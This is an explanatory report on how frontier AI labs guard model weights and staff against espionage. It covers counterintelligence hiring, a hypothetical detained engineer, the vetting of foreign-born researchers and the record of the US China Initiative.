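Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once AI can replace top research teams. It also recommends that controls then bind every insider, including the chief executive. But Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally. It argues that a careful company that pauses to add protections would fall behind careless ones, which would then set the pace.

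That argument is stronger for pausing development than for guarding weights. Better security at Anthropic protects its model whatever its competitors do. But it would achieve less if a thief could take a similar model from another lab, and it would slow the company down. Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can access, all of which could delay research.

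The company expects the job to get harder because it is renting computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than labs are improving their defences. As labs get better at blocking distillation and checking their customers, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison. The labs also have more secrets worth stealing. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that threaten current encryption.

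Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that AI labs should be "required to do a lot more". RAND studied how other dangerous industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, enforce security rules. It concluded that written requirements work only if somebody capable is in charge, checks compliance and can punish failure. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Marketplace that some AI companies might not want the oversight that defence companies accept.

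### Turnstiles and former spies

OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, according to Constantin. It has recruited from the CIA, and a former FBI agent has run its corporate security since August 2025. At Meta, the team working on the most advanced models has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it vets staff strictly, and it has hired people from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its employees.

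*The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025, while OpenAI had hired 22 and Nvidia 16. The numbers come from a company that tracks workforce data, so they depend on how it classifies jobs. They also show little about the new staff's authority, which matters more than headcount when a boss will not listen to a warning about a friend. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told the magazine that companies need a way to intervene in such cases.

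Physical security does little to protect a lab that gives access to outsiders. In April 2026, workers at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key and could use an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they did not gain access to the model's weights.

Government agencies now help the labs directly. The NSA told Lotz that it was working with them to defend against foreign intelligence services. A new CIA unit also briefs American labs on where Chinese AI research is advancing or struggling, according to a *Washington Post* report described by Stan (2026) in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*. These briefings need not include stolen trade secrets, but they make it harder for American officials to insist that their spying does not help American companies. They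 could also put travelling staff in more danger, because a Chinese security officer who arrests an engineer from one of these labs can now point to a reported link between the engineer's employer and the CIA.

### An engineer detained at an airport

In a hypothetical case, an engineer who trains models at an American lab is a US citizen born abroad. When she flies back to see her parents, security officers stop her at the airport.

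In the first hour, the officers take her phone and laptop and tell her to unlock them. Switched-off devices are much harder to break into than devices that are only locked, but this stops mattering once she gives up the passcode. A clean device is better protection. It holds only what she needs for the trip, and the lab wipes or destroys it afterwards. An officer who finds an almost empty phone may decide that she is hiding something, so she should have a letter saying that her employer gives clean devices to everybody who travels.

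Her access to the lab's systems would be more useful to the officers than her files. When she logs in, her browser stores a token that keeps her logged in, and anyone who copies it can use her account until it expires. Three of the controls on Anthropic's list would help: holders of powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, only authorised devices work, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved places. The officers' best option would be to use her own laptop, make her log in with her security key, and route the connection through an American address, as North Korean remote workers do.

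A lab can close a traveling researcher's account in seconds, but it may take a day to learn that she is in trouble. She could promise to send a message after passing through immigration, and the lab could cut her off if the message is two hours late, but officers detaining her would still have those two hours to use her account. It is safer to suspend her access before she leaves, so that she can truthfully say she has none to hand over. Google already limited network access automatically for staff in China when Ding worked at the company. The lab should restore access only in person, because an officer could be sitting beside her when she calls the help desk.

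If a researcher detained abroad still has access to model weights, the main defence is the rule that several people must approve any copying of them. Intelligence officers could force her to write to a colleague that a deadline is slipping and she needs quick approval. Colleagues are more likely to refuse if they know that she is travelling and that the rules forbid such requests from abroad.

In the first week, the officers move on to asking the detained researcher where the lab keeps its weights, who approves access, what triggers an alarm and which guard lets people through without a badge. They also ask which of her colleagues are in debt, are having an affair or have parents living where the officers' service can reach them. The answers are short and easy to check, and a hacker or recruiter could use them the same day.

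A lab can limit this damage beforehand by telling employees only what they need to know about its security for their work. Anthropic has chosen to be more open. It redacts its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* so that attackers don't learn too much about its current protections, but gives all full-time employees the full version. This lets them check whether the company is keeping its word, but it also means a captor could question any of them about the redacted passages.

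Once a lab learns that one of its researchers has been arrested, it should assume that she has answered every question. It can change the approvers and procedures she knew, warn the colleagues whose weaknesses she could describe, and cancel their trips. Other things she knew, such as the location of a data centre, can't be changed within a week.

Support for a detained researcher and her family matters because interrogators use isolation. A convention between the United States and China requires each country to report the arrest of the other's citizens within four days, allow a first consular visit within two days after that, and permit visits at least monthly. Youlin Chen received monthly visits, but they did not stop the questioning or get him a lawyer any sooner. If the researcher entered on her native country's passport, officials there may treat her as its citizen and refuse consular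 visits.

If a researcher is detained abroad, the lab can appoint one person to deal with her family, keep paying her salary and hire a lawyer. Labs should tell researchers about this support before they travel, because a prisoner who knows her family can pay the mortgage has less reason to accept an interrogator's offer. The lab should also say as little as possible about a detained researcher's job, since calling her irreplaceable would lead her captors to demand more for her release.

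**The first year.** With enough time, the captor can go after her research know-how. This would resemble Gernot Zippe's years at Sukhumi more than an ordinary interrogation. The captor's engineers could ask her why a training run failed, test her explanation on a computing cluster, and come back with more questions.

Restricting what employees know about other projects is the only measure that does much to limit what they could reveal. Someone who prepared data and never saw the results of a new training method cannot explain those results. But researchers learn from hearing about each other's failures, so a lab that stops them from talking will repeat more mistakes. The restriction is probably justified only for the few ideas that would save a competitor a year.

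A clean laptop or a second approver cannot stop a detained engineer from revealing what she knows, such as the fact that a method works at large scale, which takes only one sentence to say. The lab also cannot protect her parents if they live in the country that is holding her. The most effective precaution is for her not to travel there. A lab that pays an engineer several hundred thousand dollars a year can afford to fly her parents to a safer country for a holiday, although that does not help if they are too ill to travel or their government will not let them leave.

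### Should labs avoid hiring foreigners?

After the arrest at OpenAI, Sexton asked in a headline how many foreign workers at American AI firms are spies. Nobody has a good estimate, but there is data on how many researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, using the country of their first degree as a rough guide to their origin. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned that degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The figures are four years old and include universities as well as companies, but they suggest that a lab that hired only Americans would lose more than half of its best candidates.

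The main argument for stricter vetting is that a foreign government can pressure even loyal employees through their families. It can threaten a researcher's parents, refuse to let a brother leave the country or offer a sick relative better treatment. A Chinese law from 2017 also requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. People with no relatives in an authoritarian country are harder to pressure in this way, so a lab that ignores the difference overlooks a real risk. Vetting people only when they are hired is not enough, since the pressure may start years later.

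Excluding people by nationality is a poor defense against insider espionage. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 600 were born abroad. Five of the 1,000 would pass secrets to a foreign state, and four of those five were born abroad. Dismissing all 600 would remove four spies and 596 honest researchers, and leave one spy in the lab. Two-person approval would make theft harder for all five.

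A state can also adapt by recruiting people who pass the test. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer born in the United States, sold secrets to Chinese intelligence when he was short of money, and a jury convicted him in 2018. The 596 honest researchers might also take their skills abroad, as Qian Xuesen did.

American law generally forbids employers to reject applicants because of their national origin, but it makes an exception for jobs that require a security clearance. The NSA was reportedly considering requiring clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, and normally only citizens can get one. Such a requirement would shut out many foreign researchers, even if no lab chose to exclude them.

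Security clearance investigators ask about relatives abroad and judge each case separately, based on how close the relationship is and how the foreign government could exploit it. Labs would do well to ask the same questions of everyone with access to model weights, regardless of citizenship, and could also ask about debts and outside jobs. Where possible, they should respond to honest answers with help or a change of duties, so that nobody has a reason to hide that a relative has been threatened.

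### The record of the China Initiative

The United States has already tried a counter-espionage campaign focused on one country, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to combat the theft of trade secrets. Some of its cases were strong, and the department counted the conviction of the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun among them.

Many others had little to do with spying. In December 2021 the journalists Guo, Aloe and Hao published a database in *MIT Technology Review* of 77 cases they had linked to the initiative. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the roughly 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate understates how well the prosecutors did, because some cases were still open and many defendants were in China, where American courts could not try them.

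Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or funding. They won a conviction against Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, for lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme. But at the trial of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, an FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly told the university that Hu was linked to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu. Four months later prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after learning that he had not been required to disclose the connections.

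The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no sign that prejudice had driven the prosecutions, but that grouping cases by country had created a harmful impression of bias. The House of Representatives voted in 2024 to revive the initiative, but the Senate did not pass the bill.

The programme also frightened people it never investigated. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023), a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had considered leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even half those shares would be a serious loss for a country trying to stay ahead of China in research.

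AI labs risk repeating the initiative's drift towards disclosure cases. Missing paperwork is much easier to find than espionage, and a security team that has to show results will be tempted to look for it among people with Chinese names. Undisclosed jobs can still be important clues, as Ding's was, so a lab can require all staff to declare outside work, whatever their background and whether the work is in the United States or abroad.

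### If AI does more of the research

A captured researcher may become less valuable as AI takes over more of the work. This is an inference from how the labs now operate, and no case has tested it. Anthropic says its model Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company adds to its products. It also says AI makes its research significantly faster, though it does not believe the speed has doubled (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

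An engineer who reviews code instead of writing it will remember less of it. Without her usual AI tools, she would also be less able to reproduce her work for a captor. Her knowledge will go out of date sooner if research speeds up.

But some of her knowledge could become more valuable, because a captor with capable AI agents of its own would no longer need her to carry out the work. If she described an idea, the agents could test several versions of it overnight. People who set the direction of research would be especially useful prisoners, because they know which of many automated experiments produced something important.

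The bigger change is that a thief could use stolen weights to do AI research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A state that stole such a model, and had enough chips to run it, would gain the equivalent of a research staff as well as a product. It would then have less reason to question an engineer at length about how she trains models and more reason to get her login quickly.
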